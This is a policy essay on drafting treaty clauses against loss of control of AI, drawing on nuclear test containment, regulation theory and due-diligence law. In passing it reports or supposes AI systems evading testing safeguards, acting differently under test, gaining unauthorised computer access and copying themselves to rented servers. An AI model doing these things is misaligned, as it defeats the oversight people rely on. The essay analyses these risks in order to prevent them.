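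The panel could not forbid a test, and nobody ever defined "adequate" numerically. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the word could have meant a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a leak, depending on how much a person valued testing. Still, up to 1989 officials had never asked for permission to fire a test that any member had graded C.

The panel still made mistakes. It rejected the first site proposed for a 1980 test called Riola, so the laboratory moved the test to another site, which earned eight As. The bomb then exploded with only a small fraction of its expected force, a plug failed, and radioactive gas escaped. In 1971 the panel had correctly predicted that a test called Diagonal Line would probably leak, because the rock would give off carbon dioxide, but members thought nobody could detect the leak off the site. Officials decided the test was worth the risk,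 and monitors detected the leak off the site. Of the more than 200 tests after Baneberry, 4 leaked because containment failed, and monitors detected 2 of those leaks off the site.

### The quantities released

The figures below are in curies, a unit of radioactivity. A one-kiloton explosion in the open air releases about 10 million curies. The American column comes from the Office of Technology Assessment. The Soviet column adds up the large releases at one Arctic test site, Novaya Zemlya, listed in *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin and Leith, 2001).

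| Period | US underground tests (curies) | Soviet underground tests at Novaya Zemlya (curies) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the treaty | 14.8 to 18.6 million | no tests |
| From the treaty to the end of 1970 | 6.7 to 10.5 million | over 13 million |
| 1971 to 1988 | 54,000 | about 2.4 million |

The American ranges are wide because the Office gives a single total, 3.8 million curies, for 26 smaller releases between 1958 and 1970. Radioactivity also fades quickly, and the two countries may have measured it at different times after each explosion, so only large differences between the columns are meaningful.

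The Office compares the 54,000 curies released after Baneberry with the 25.3 million released up to and including it. Reading this as a comparison of releases before and after the ban would overstate the treaty's effect, because three tests in 1962 account for well over half of the larger figure. The steepest fall came after Baneberry, seven years into the treaty.

A few bad tests also dominate the totals. One of the 1962 tests released 11 million curies, and Baneberry released 6.7 million. If Baneberry had not leaked, releases in the treaty's first seven years would have totaled at most 3.8 million curies, and historians might now say the clause worked immediately. Most of the 54,000 curies released after 1970 were vented deliberately. In 1986, gas from a test called Mighty Oak broke through two of the three barriers in its tunnel and destroyed equipment worth $32 million. The operators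 then vented 36,000 curies over several weeks, when the weather was suitable, as they cleared the tunnel.

### Soviet leaks under the same clause

The Soviet Union had conducted only two underground tests before it signed the treaty. Adushkin and Leith describe how it built up a system much like the American one. An Interagency Commission of about 25 specialists, from the ministries concerned and the Academy of Sciences, examined the rock, depth and plugs for each test and could send a design back for changes. Engineers choosing a depth had to meet two basic conditions: radiation safety for the people taking part or living nearby, and compliance with the 1963 treaty.

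When small explosions leaked in 1964 and 1965 at relative depths that had contained larger ones, the engineers rewrote their formula. This is the best evidence that the clause affected decisions about underground tests. But Vitaly Adushkin, a source for this account, sat on the commission for many years, so he had reason to present its work as careful and lawful.

The Soviet Union also read the treaty leniently. Adushkin and Leith report that where the English text has "debris", the Russian has a word meaning "fallout", which suggests something that settles on the ground. Soviet officials took the clause to mean that air leaving the country must not carry more of the relevant isotopes than the world's background level. The Americans were lenient too, treating a test as lawful if nobody detected debris abroad. Neither reading matches the plain words, under which any debris abroad is a violation.

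Even on the Soviet reading, the record was poor. About half of the underground tests at Semipalatinsk, the main site, in what is now Kazakhstan, leaked gas, though usually not much. Novaya Zemlya was worse because the rock there contained water and sometimes carbonates, which turn into gas when heated. One test there released 10 million curies in 1966, and another released more than a million in 1984, twenty-one years after the treaty. Russian scientists told Adushkin and Leith's project that they had solved containment sometime between 1985 and 1990, but the list of leaks includes a "significant vent" in September 1987.

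Foreign complaints had little visible effect. The United States asked the Soviet Union to explain debris that American monitors had picked up in January 1965, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet leaks had violated the treaty. The Soviet Union kept testing until 1990. The treaty had no court, inspectors or fines, so a state whose tests leaked risked little more than embarrassment.

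### Digging with nuclear bombs

The debris of January 1965 came from an explosion that worked as planned, fifteen months after the treaty took effect. Soviet engineers had buried a bomb 178 metres under the bed of the Shagan river to make a reservoir, and the blast left a crater 415 metres wide and 100 metres deep. According to a 1993 tally that Adushkin and Leith cite, this was the only underground test at Semipalatinsk that dropped identifiable fallout outside the Soviet Union.

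Nuclear excavation of this kind differs from a leak because a bomb that digs a crater has to throw rock into the air, some of it radioactive. Here the clause forbade something governments wanted. It covers "any other nuclear explosion", so calling a blast peaceful does not exempt it.

The United States founded its Plowshare programme in 1957 to find civilian uses for nuclear explosives, and in 1962 the programme moved 12 million tons of earth with a single bomb. Planners then proposed to dig a second canal through Panama. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they estimated that this would take about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons, and that 16,000 square kilometres would have to be evacuated until several months after the digging. It is hard to see how anyone could have done this on a narrow isthmus without breaking the treaty many times.

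But the Office does not name the treaty as a reason for abandoning the canal. In 1968, five years after signing, the United States set off three more excavation tests. The last, Schooner, spread radioactivity beyond the test site, and officials approved no more. The programme ended in the early 1970s, when it was clear that the public would not accept any radioactivity from it, and the logistics also looked daunting. The clause did not stop either country from digging craters at home, but it would probably have blocked the canal if public opinion had not, unless the parties had agreed to relax it.

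### How much the treaty changed

Domestic pressure explains much of the American improvement. Americans living downwind of the tests had complained about fallout before there was a treaty. The standard officials adopted after Baneberry was also far stricter than the clause. Under it, a test counted as a success only if normal equipment detected no radioactivity outside the test site, which is hundreds of kilometres from the nearest foreign country. If fear of a breach had been the main motive, officials could have tolerated a good deal of contamination in Nevada and Utah.

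France never signed the treaty, yet Adushkin and Leith list it with the United States and the Soviet Union among the countries that developed containment rules stricter than the clause. This is rough evidence that a state running underground tests for decades will learn to contain them even without the treaty, if only to protect its own people and equipment.

Smaller bombs also helped. Several of the worst Soviet leaks had come from explosions in the megaton range, and in 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons. The decline in Soviet leaks after 1970 may therefore owe as much to that limit as to better plugs.

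Comparing the United States with the Soviet Union also gives evidence against crediting the clause with most of the improvement. Both had signed the same treaty, but between 1971 and 1988 Novaya Zemlya alone released more than forty times as much radioactivity as all American tests. Geology explains part of the gap, since Nevada's dry, porous rock absorbs gas. Politics probably explains some of it too. Until 1987 the Soviet public heard about tests only from occasional newspaper notices, whereas Americans could respond to the Baneberry leak by suing, protesting and voting.

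The treaty still had a real but modest effect. It ruled out using shallow pits and open shafts to get around the ban on atmospheric tests. It meant Soviet engineers had to design tests to keep radioactive debris inside the national border, and it gave American officials a legal reason, as well as a medical one, to take the Baneberry leak seriously. American releases fell more than a hundredfold after 1970. This seems to have been mainly a response to Baneberry itself, though nobody can cleanly separate the legal and medical motives because the same officials had both.

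The objection to accident bans therefore fails in this case, but only narrowly. Although no government wanted leaks, the clause affected how deep they dug. But its wording let them choose the cheapest way to comply, which was not always the safest. For instance, the Soviet commission set weather conditions for each test, and a wind blowing inland can keep a leak legal without reducing its size.

### Which conditions hold for AI

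The clause had as much effect as it did partly because wind carried evidence of a breach abroad. The treaty created no monitoring system, but other countries' instruments could detect the debris. Some of the gases also decay within hours or days, so finding them abroad points to a recent explosion. An AI system that gets out of control may leave traces abroad if it breaks into foreign computers. But if it only ignores a shutdown command inside its developer's own data centre, no foreign government will notice, and a clause based on effects abroad would not apply.

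Nuclear engineers also had many small failures to learn from. The Office of Technology Assessment acknowledges that they found out about clay, carbonates and faults mostly from tests that leaked. AI developers have small failures to learn from too, since their systems have already got past operators' limits in 2026. But the rock under Nevada stays the same from year to year, whereas developers replace their models within months, and a fix for one model may not work on the next. Unlike rock, an AI system may also behave differently during tests, and experts at The Future Society's London session feared that tests may not reveal what a system is really pursuing.

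The harm from even the worst nuclear leak was also limited. The Office estimated that the complete failure of a 150-kiloton test would release about as much radioactivity as a 15-kiloton explosion in the open air, and the United States had set off 25 such explosions of that size or larger in Nevada. The leak would have been a disaster, but people could still have investigated it and changed the rules, whereas the worst forms of loss of control of AI might leave nobody able to do so.

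The largest difference is that nuclear engineers could dig deeper, choose drier rock or add another plug, and then test anyway. The United States was still conducting about a dozen tests a year in the late 1980s, so compliance did little to limit its testing. AI developers have no formula for how much containment is enough. They can cut a system off from the internet while they test it, which is probably the nearest equivalent, but they can't sell it in that condition to customers who want it to work online. Under a clause like the one in the 1963 treaty, a developer would have to keep such a system off the market or release it and risk a breach. A government that read the clause as leniently as Washington and Moscow read theirs would probably let the developer release the system.

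## Choosing what the clause forbids

The negotiators of 1963 specified the result they wanted and let each government decide how to achieve it. A treaty on AI could do the same, or it could apply earlier, when an AI system does something dangerous, when its developer tests it, or when the developer decides to build it. The four draft clauses below are all meant to prevent loss of control, but each applies at a different point.

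- A, an outcome ban: "No Party shall allow an AI system in its territory to act outside what its developers and operators authorised in a way that they cannot promptly stop or correct."
- B, a behavioural line: "Each Party shall ensure that no AI system in its territory copies itself without its developer's permission, or enters a computer without the permission of that computer's owner, whoever has ordered it to."
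- C, a precaution duty: "Each Party shall require developers of the AI systems in the annex to keep them off the internet during testing, to let independent experts test them before release, and to maintain a means of shutting them down that the systems cannot alter."
- D, a development limit: "No Party shall permit anyone to build an AI system in the annex until the developer has shown a regulator that people will be able to stop and correct it at any time."

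Clause B requires the developer's permission for copying because an AI agent with a budget could get a server owner's permission by renting the server.

Suppose a company starts building a system covered by the annex in January, without showing that it will be controllable. In May, engineers test the system on a machine that is still connected to the internet. On 3 June it copies itself to a rented server. The engineers notice on 5 June, but they can't reach the server's owner, and the copy runs until 12 June. If the government lets all this happen, it breaches D in January, C in May and B on 3 June. It breaches A some time after that, on a date that lawyers could dispute. If the engineers had reached the server's owner at once, the government might not have breached A at all.

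A drafter can compare the clauses by asking four questions about each.

| Clause | Can anyone check it before harm occurs? | Does a government know what to do? | Can drafters define it? | What does it cost a state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Roughly, though "promptly" invites disputes | Almost nothing until an accident |
| B | Sometimes, if the behaviour comes before the harm | It knows what to stop but not how | Well for copying, badly for power seeking | Little for copying, more for break-ins |
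| C | Yes, with inspectors | Yes | Yes, but the measures go out of date | Money and delay |
| D | Yes, if others can find out what it is building | Yes, it refuses permission | Only if states agree on what counts as proof | Possibly its best AI products |

### Regulating results and regulating conduct

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate companies. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, divide a company's work into planning, acting and output, and classify rules by the stage at which the regulator steps in. A regulator can make a company study its own hazards and write procedures for dealing with them (planning), require particular equipment (acting), or limit workers' exposure to a chemical (output). Clauses A and B regulate outputs, since developers generally don't want to lose control of their systems or have them make unauthorised copies. C regulates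 acting and planning, while D makes the developer get approval before acting.

Rules about outputs let each company find the cheapest way to comply, but they work only if the government can measure the output at a reasonable cost. US meat inspectors traditionally judge carcasses by sight and smell, which do not reveal bacteria, and laboratory results may arrive after the meat has left the plant. Safety at a chemical plant is even harder to measure, because no laboratory test can detect it and accidents are rare. After an accident at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, American regulators made companies analyse what could go wrong in each process, write operating procedures and arrange audits every three years.

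Coglianese and Lazer mention rarity only in connection with chemical accidents, but it matters more widely. If 5 per cent of a factory's burgers carry harmful bacteria, an inspector who tests 60 of them has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. To be 95 per cent confident that a laboratory's yearly risk of losing control of an AI system is below 1 per cent, an inspector whose only evidence is the absence of accidents needs about 300 accident-free years. Ten identical laboratories could supply those in 30 years if none of them changed its technology during that time. Coglianese later joined a US expert committee that studied safety rules for industries with this problem, where the danger comes from "low-frequency, high-consequence events".

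Food safety also helps answer the objection that nobody wants to lose control of AI. No food company wants to poison its customers, yet Coglianese and Lazer cite an official estimate that unsafe food caused about 5,000 deaths and 76 million illnesses a year in the United States. They explain that investigators often can't trace an illness to a particular plant, so the company responsible doesn't bear the full cost. An AI system that causes damage through rented servers in several countries might be just as hard to trace.

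The choice of rule also depends on how much companies differ and how fast their technology changes. A regulator that oversees similar companies with stable technology can prescribe the right equipment. Coglianese and Lazer recommend rules about planning when outputs are hard to measure and companies either vary or change their methods quickly. The leading AI developers are few and use broadly similar methods, but those methods change within months. A treaty that named a test could be out of date before parliaments ratified it. So clause C probably needs an annex that a technical body can amend, and a duty on developers to look for hazards that the annex doesn't cover.

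Planning rules also have weaknesses, whether they are vague or specific. Massachusetts law requires companies that use toxic chemicals to make a "good faith and reasonable effort" to find ways of using less, which leaves plenty of room for argument. The federal rule on chemical accidents is much more specific, listing eight matters that a plant's written instructions must cover, including emergency shutdowns and restarting afterwards. Specific rules make it easier to check whether companies comply, but give them less freedom to adapt the rules to their own plants.

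Enforcement is difficult even when the rule is clear. Three years after the US Food and Drug Administration began requiring safety plans from fish processors, most processors still had plans that broke the rule. Inspectors visited once a year and looked at one product line, which was not running during about half of the visits. Companies could also leave hazards out of their plans if an inspector was unlikely to notice them.

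Coglianese and Lazer illustrate another trap with a hypothetical company deciding whether to study its own operations. The study has a 10 per cent chance of saving the company $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of revealing a problem that the regulator will make it spend $2 million to fix. On average, the study would lose the company $100,000, so the company doesn't do it. An AI developer that had to fix every fault its tests revealed, but could decide how many tests to run, would have the same reason to run fewer. This is why clause C requires the tests themselves.

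### How existing red lines are worded

Most published red lines on loss of control look like clause B because their headings name a behaviour, but their wording often goes further than the headings. The table sorts the relevant lines from IDAIS's Beijing statement and two of the eight examples from the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*.

| Line | What it rules out | Closest clause |
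|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, replication or improvement | A system that is "able to copy or improve itself" without human approval and assistance | D |
| IDAIS, power seeking | "actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | B |
| IDAIS, cyberattacks | A system that is "able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" causing serious losses | D |
| IDAIS, deception | A system that is "able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | D |
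| *Global Call*, self-replication | Developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves" without authorisation | D |
| *Global Call*, termination | Developing systems that people cannot shut down immediately if they lose meaningful control | D |

The fifth Beijing line, on help with weapons of mass destruction, mainly concerns misuse.

The words "able to" and "capable of" make a rule much broader. Dogs can be held to a strict rule against biting, but almost all of them would break a rule against being able to bite. Similarly, a system that could copy itself but never has would comply with clause B but break the first Beijing line. The scientists may not have intended this, since elsewhere in the statement they write about ensuring that systems do not cross the lines. But a negotiator who copied the line word for word would be proposing a limit on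 which systems companies may build, perhaps without realizing it.

Under the Beijing wording, a human must give "assistance" as well as approval. A system that copied itself with permission but without human help would therefore still break the rule. That is probably too strict, because companies already use software to copy other software automatically.

The *Global Call*'s termination example is somewhat circular. If loss of control means that people can't promptly stop or correct a system, then people still control any system they can switch off immediately. A ban on building systems that nobody could switch off after losing control of them therefore amounts to a ban on building systems that people could lose control of. That is close to clause D, but D requires the developer to prove that the system can be switched off. The example doesn't specify who has to prove what, so a suspicious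 neighbour might have to show that the off switch would fail.

The closest match to clause B is a list of nine behaviours in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and eight co-authors. They write that AI systems must not "autonomously create copies of themselves" and must not gain unauthorised access to computers. Most of the other items, such as defamation and discrimination, have little to do with loss of control. They stress that they do not recommend that regulators adopt every item on the list.

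They think a good line is clear enough to measure, forbids something almost everyone finds unacceptable, and applies everywhere. They admit some of their own lines fail these tests. For example, whether advice on building a weapon is effective depends on what the person asking already knows, and countries define defamation differently.

In September, 22 world leaders called for AI systems to be tested before release, a proposal that belongs with clause C. According to Hindustan Times, the leaders also want independent evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks, and governments to meet when systems cross certain capability thresholds, which the leaders have not set.

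### The burden of proof

On its own, Clause B is still open to the objection to accident bans. No state wants an AI system to copy itself without permission, just as no state wants to lose control of one. Naming the behaviour makes a breach easier to recognise and perhaps quicker to notice, but it doesn't oblige a government to do anything beforehand.

Russell and his co-authors distinguish between red lines for people who use AI, which governments can enforce mainly by punishing offenders, and red lines for the AI systems themselves, which may also need design requirements. They want developers to give "high-confidence guarantees" that their systems will comply, much as the builders of aircraft and nuclear plants do. They also think a good red line should be hard to comply with, so that simply filtering the system's output is not enough.

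The article on the OECD's AI policy website, *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, sets out the same idea as a procedure. Policymakers and experts first define clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then narrow the grey area between them by studying particular cases. Developers then have to prove that their systems won't cross the line, and if they can't, they "must go back to the drawing board". On this reading, a red line against self-copying changes what developers do before any system has copied itself.

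This is a good reply, but it supports a different clause from the one most people would write. Clause B, as drafted above, puts no burden of proof on anyone. For the argument to apply, a drafter would have to add a sentence such as "No developer shall release a system in the annex until it has shown a regulator that the system will comply." Without that sentence, a government could agree to Clause B and then wait to see what happened.

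Developers would then need a way to provide the proof. In the OECD article, the campaigners admit that developers of current language models probably have none, for two reasons. First, nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to make confident numerical predictions about their behavior. Second, a better analysis would probably show that the models do cross the lines, because developers train them to imitate human writing, and people often protect themselves in ways an AI system must not.

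Testing alone can't easily fill the gap. Suppose users give a system a million tasks a day, and testers have watched it do 10,000 similar tasks without copying itself. They can be 95 per cent confident that it copies itself in fewer than about 3 in every 10,000 tasks, but that still allows up to 300 unauthorised copies a day. To show with the same confidence that the system would average less than one a year, they would need more than a billion tests without a copy. Even this assumes that users behave like the testers. Some users deliberately search for prompts that defeat a system's safeguards, so the campaigners want systems to behave safely for "essentially all human inputs".

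The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts to review methods for estimating AI risk. They trace the nuclear method to a 1975 study in which engineers broke down a catastrophic reactor failure into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a machine might fail. Jackson and colleagues think nobody can do so for the most advanced AI systems, because these systems have so many uses and operate in such varied conditions. They also point out that a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use, is not designed to cover every possible risk or to produce a probability.

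Compliance may be easier to prove for some lines than for others. Russell and his co-authors recommend built-in safeguards that would prevent a breach even if the argument for the system's safety were wrong. To prevent copying, a developer might limit how much data can leave its computers. If a model's files take up 2 terabytes and the limit is 1 gigabyte a day, a complete copy would take more than five years, whatever the system was trying to do. A busy commercial service would have to send out more than that, so the developer would also need to check what the traffic contained. The method is useless for a model published for anyone to download. But it lets engineers rely on the properties of the network, which they can assess much better than what the model will do. Nobody could build a similar barrier against power seeking, because a system can gain influence through ordinary conversation.

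It also matters when developers must prove compliance. Russell and his co-authors discuss registration, licensing and certification before deployment, but a developer can lose control of a system before it has any customers. According to Hindustan Times, the leaders who signed the September call wrote that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computers. If developers have to prove compliance only before release, the clause doesn't cover accidents in the laboratory. If they have to prove it before training, clause B becomes clause D for every line they can't yet prove compliance with.

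The campaigners accept this, arguing in the OECD article that the required level of safety should depend on what humanity needs to protect itself, not on whether developers can meet it. That position is consistent, but a government might sign what looks like a ban on self-copying and then find that it had banned its largest AI companies from selling their main product. Its regulator would be under great pressure to accept ordinary test results as proof. If it gave in, clause B would work like a fairly weak version of clause C, in which developers run some tests and carry on. A drafter who wants to prevent this has to specify how much evidence is enough, and negotiating that would probably be difficult.

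### Are the lines too vague?

After the *Global Call* appeared, a critic argued in an online forum that its examples weren't red lines. A red line, on this view, is a threshold that everyone can recognise and that triggers drastic action when someone crosses it. The critic found no such threshold for self-replication, since AI models simply keep improving on the relevant tests. The critic also pointed out that governments already use AI for mass surveillance and that many systems already impersonate people. To show how little the format excludes, the critic made up three bad red lines in the same style, including one against AI systems that threaten the jobs of a substantial part of the population. The critic also worried that people had signed the call with very different rules in mind and would later disagree about them.

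Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the campaigners, replied that the call was only a first step and agreed that "the next step is pushing for concrete red lines". He said that including a specific line in the text would probably have sunk the project. The team was unsure about the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He also argued that a threshold can be arbitrary and still be useful. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants accept a yearly chance of catastrophe, such as 1 in 10,000, and could have chosen a number ten times higher or lower. A technical body could set such numbers for AI and update them as the science improves, so the treaty wouldn't have to contain them.

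Segerie is right that arbitrary limits can work. A town's speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is arbitrary, but a driver can read the speed on a dial. Nuclear engineers likewise have a method for estimating the risk they limit to 1 in 10,000. Jackson and colleagues find that current AI thresholds are mostly qualitative. They give the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon, which is a real worry but too vague to enforce consistently. Agreeing on a number would not help much if nobody could tell whether a system exceeded it.

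He also pointed to thresholds that companies had already set for themselves. In OpenAI's safety framework, one sign of critical self-improvement is that AI produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. The company would then halt further development until it had adequate safeguards. This threshold is more precise than anything in the *Global Call*, but if the company waited for that sign, it would stop only after several months of very fast progress. An earlier sign in the framework, an AI research scientist of superhuman ability, is much harder to measure.

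The criticism applies more strongly to lines about what a system can do than to lines about what it does. The ability to copy itself may grow gradually from one model to the next, so any threshold for it is a judgement. An act of copying is easier to identify, because an unauthorised copy is either running on a server or it isn't. The OECD article also describes self-replication as comparatively easy to define and power seeking as hard. It tentatively defines power seeking as an action that gives a system "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". This would cover an AI agent that downloads a manual it needs for its work, or one that buys a faster computer at its user's request. Drafters could exclude such cases one by one, but that would take a long time.

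Improvement is harder to define than copying, even when a clause forbids only the act. An AI system that fixes a slow piece of its own code has improved itself, and a drafter has to decide whether states want to forbid this. The *Global Call* example addresses this with the word "significantly", but states would then have to agree on what counts as significant.

### What each version would cost a state

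Recent UN talks show how states respond to a proposed ban on something they want. The talks, held in Geneva on weapons that select and attack targets without human control, ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on a set of rules and that, according to activists, most countries supported work towards a treaty. The activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that, for the fourteenth year, states had agreed only to talk. The definitions in these talks are difficult too, but the main obstacle seems to be that powerful armies want the weapons.

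By that standard, clause A should be easy to sign, and so should the half of clause B about copying. The half about break-ins would meet more resistance, because intelligence agencies break into foreign computers and some will want AI systems to do it for them. Clause B forbids this "whoever has ordered it", so governments would probably ask for an exemption. A broad exemption would also make accidents harder to judge, because a state whose AI system had accidentally broken into a foreign network could claim the break-in was espionage, or refuse to comment. It would be better to exempt only break-ins that a named official had approved in advance, and to require a confidential record of the approval.

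States would give up the most under clause D, because they could lose products they already sell. Clause C falls in between, because it would slow developers down and cost them money, but they could comply using methods they already have. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and release advanced AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If so, C is probably the most useful clause that many states might sign soon. If they added the copying half of clause B, they would give up little more, and other governments would have a specific event to complain about if the precautions failed.

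## Adding a duty to take precautions

International lawyers know precaution duties like clause C well, mostly from pollution disputes, and judge a state's effort by the standard of due diligence. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, described what due diligence involves in its *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001). Governments have never turned the articles into a treaty, but international judges have cited them, and a drafter can borrow much from them.

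### What due diligence requires

A government first has to find out which activities in its territory are dangerous. Under the Commission's articles, a risk counts if a properly informed observer would have recognised it, even if the people in charge underestimated it. The articles cover unlikely disasters as well as lesser harm that is likely. A government that dismisses loss of control as too abstract would therefore still have duties if competent outsiders could see the danger. It also could not wait for scientists to agree. In an advisory opinion on deep-sea mining, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), judges at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) held that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of danger, even when the scientific evidence is insufficient.

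The government then has to assess the risk before the activity starts. Under the Commission's articles, states must require permission for any activity that might significantly harm another country, and new permission for any major change to it. If the assessment shows such a risk, the government must inform the countries concerned and wait up to six months for their reply, but they cannot veto the activity. For AI, a major change might mean training a much more capable model on the same computers, or giving an existing model access to the internet. A developer might have replaced the model by the time the reply arrived.

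Assessment is now so common that the International Court of Justice has said general international law may require it for industrial projects that could do significant harm across a border. But the Court also found that general international law doesn't specify what an assessment must contain. A treaty that only required states to "assess" AI systems would let each state choose its own tests, including easy ones.

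States can also have a duty to regulate private companies. The Pacific state of Nauru was sponsoring a seabed mining company and wanted to know what it would owe if the company did damage. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, sponsoring states had a responsibility "to ensure" that their contractors obeyed the rules. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) based its answer on that wording, which it read as a duty to make best efforts. If a company breaks the rules, the sponsoring state is responsible only if it failed to make suitable laws or to enforce them.

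This reading affects clause B in the previous section, under which each state "shall ensure" that no AI system copies itself without permission. A tribunal could well treat the clause as a duty of effort, although it looks like an obligation of result. Drafters who want states to be responsible for every unauthorised copy have to state that explicitly.

The judges also held poorer sponsoring states to the same general duty as richer ones, although the duty of precaution may be stricter for richer states. They feared that mining companies would otherwise set up subsidiaries wherever the rules were weakest. AI developers could do the same, since they can rent or build data centres in many countries.

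The duty requires governments to keep monitoring risks as well as make laws. The Commission gives the example of a safe reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake. Similarly, an AI model might become dangerous when someone discovers a way around its safeguards. After an accident at the chemical company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged responsibility for a lack of due diligence, since better regulation of the industry might have prevented the accident.

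Finally, states must take more care as the danger grows and as knowledge improves. The Commission expects much more care over activities that could cause a catastrophe, and wants governments to keep up with new technology. A state also cannot use weak national law as an excuse. In the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, over warships built in Britain for the Confederacy, Britain argued that it owed only the care governments usually take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators objected that a state must amend its laws when they are insufficient. By the same reasoning, a government could not defend itself by saying it had no legal power to inspect an AI laboratory.

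In July 2025, the International Court of Justice applied due diligence to climate change in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but carries weight with lawyers. The Court called the standard stringent because the threat to the climate is serious. It advised that a government can break international law by failing to regulate emissions from private companies. It also found that, although states set their own targets under the Paris Agreement, their discretion is limited. An AI treaty will probably have to leave some choice of safeguards to each government, and the Court's approach would limit that choice.

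### Proving that a state was careless

Argentina's case against Uruguay over two pulp mills planned beside their shared river shows how hard it is to prove a lack of due diligence. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations by authorising the mills before completing the notification and talks that a 1975 treaty required. But the Court rejected Argentina's pollution claim, finding "no conclusive evidence" of a lack of due diligence (quoted in Cariboni, 2010, *World Court Highlights Environmental Vulnerability of Uruguay River*).

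Argentina argued that, as a matter of precaution, Uruguay should have to prove that the mill was harmless. The International Court of Justice (2010) disagreed, holding that whoever asserts a fact must prove it, though the other side should help produce the evidence. Meeting that burden was hard for Argentina, even though it could take samples from the river. It would be harder for a state that suspected carelessness in a foreign AI laboratory, because it would need records that only the laboratory had.

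In Argentina's case against Uruguay, dates and official letters were enough to show that Uruguay had skipped a step. Showing that Uruguay had taken too little care required scientific evidence, and Argentina didn't have enough. A duty to take precautions should therefore consist, as far as possible, of specific steps that a state has either taken or not taken. It should also specify who has to prove what. A June 2001 draft of the Commission's commentary placed a heavier burden of proof on the state where the activity takes place, and an AI treaty could adopt that rule expressly.

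But Argentina gained little from winning on procedure. The Court treated its declaration that Uruguay had broken the treaty as a sufficient remedy, and the finished mill kept running.

Without a new treaty, it is also unclear how far the Commission's articles apply to AI. They cover only harm that crosses a border through an activity's "physical consequences", as smoke and polluted water do. The Commission added this limit mainly to exclude the effects of economic policy. An AI system that disables a foreign hospital's computers ultimately causes physical harm, but lawyers could argue for years over whether stolen passwords and copied files are enough of a physical link. A treaty could avoid this argument with one sentence extending the duty to harm done through computer networks.

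### Two treaties about nuclear accidents

In September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. It begins with a duty to take precautions. Each side promised to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its existing arrangements against the accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. That wording left each government to decide how much effort was enough. There were no inspections, and the two sides agreed to consult only when both wished to.

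This promise seems to have had little effect on precautions, since it is hard to find a safeguard that either side added because of it. The United States began putting coded locks on some of its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, well before the agreement. Its navy added such locks to submarine missiles only in the 1990s, after an American review of the risks. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, later claimed that the air force had set the codes for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977, which the air force denied. If Americans could disagree about this decades later, Soviet officials could hardly have known whether the United States was keeping its promise. The agreement may still have helped the two governments trust each other in a crisis.

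The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994, eight years after the Chernobyl disaster, is much more demanding. It covers civil nuclear power plants on land. Each party must have a licensing system, forbid anyone to run a plant without a licence, and keep its regulator effectively separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power. If a party can't make an old plant safe enough, it must close the plant as soon as practicable, though it may consider its energy needs when setting the date.

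About every three years, each party to the Convention writes a national report. The other parties review it and send questions, and they all discuss it at a meeting in Vienna. The Convention provides for no fines or inspectors. Its supporters expect governments to improve their plants to avoid looking bad in front of their peers.

Japan's experience counts against that theory. The rule was clear and Japan was a party from the start, but through several rounds of review its nuclear regulator still belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Japan created a separate regulator only in 2012, the year after the accident at Fukushima. A commission appointed by its parliament blamed the accident partly on collusion between regulators and the industry.

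Some of Europe's riskiest reactors, in Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia, closed during the Convention's first fifteen years. But the European Union had made closing them a condition of membership, which was a much stronger incentive than the approval of other regulators. Peer review may still have helped in less visible ways, but nobody can measure that effect.

### What the duty would contain for AI

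Experience with nuclear and environmental treaties suggests adding more definite steps to clause C, such as these:

1. Before a developer trains a system in the annex, lets its own staff use it or releases it, the developer shall write a safety case for that stage.
2. The developer shall train and test the system without a connection to the internet, and shall monitor everything the system does with software tools.
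3. An auditor whom the regulator chooses shall test these safeguards, and shall send any objections to the regulator and to the other Parties.
4. The developer shall renew the safety case every six months, and whenever it gives the system new tools or wider access.

Under this draft the auditor can object but can't stop the work, like the American panel that graded underground nuclear tests after Baneberry. Giving the auditor a veto would turn the clause into a limit on development.

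The first step starts before training so that it covers accidents in the laboratory. Safety cases are structured arguments that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. They can cover this early stage too. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to justify developing a system as well as deploying it.

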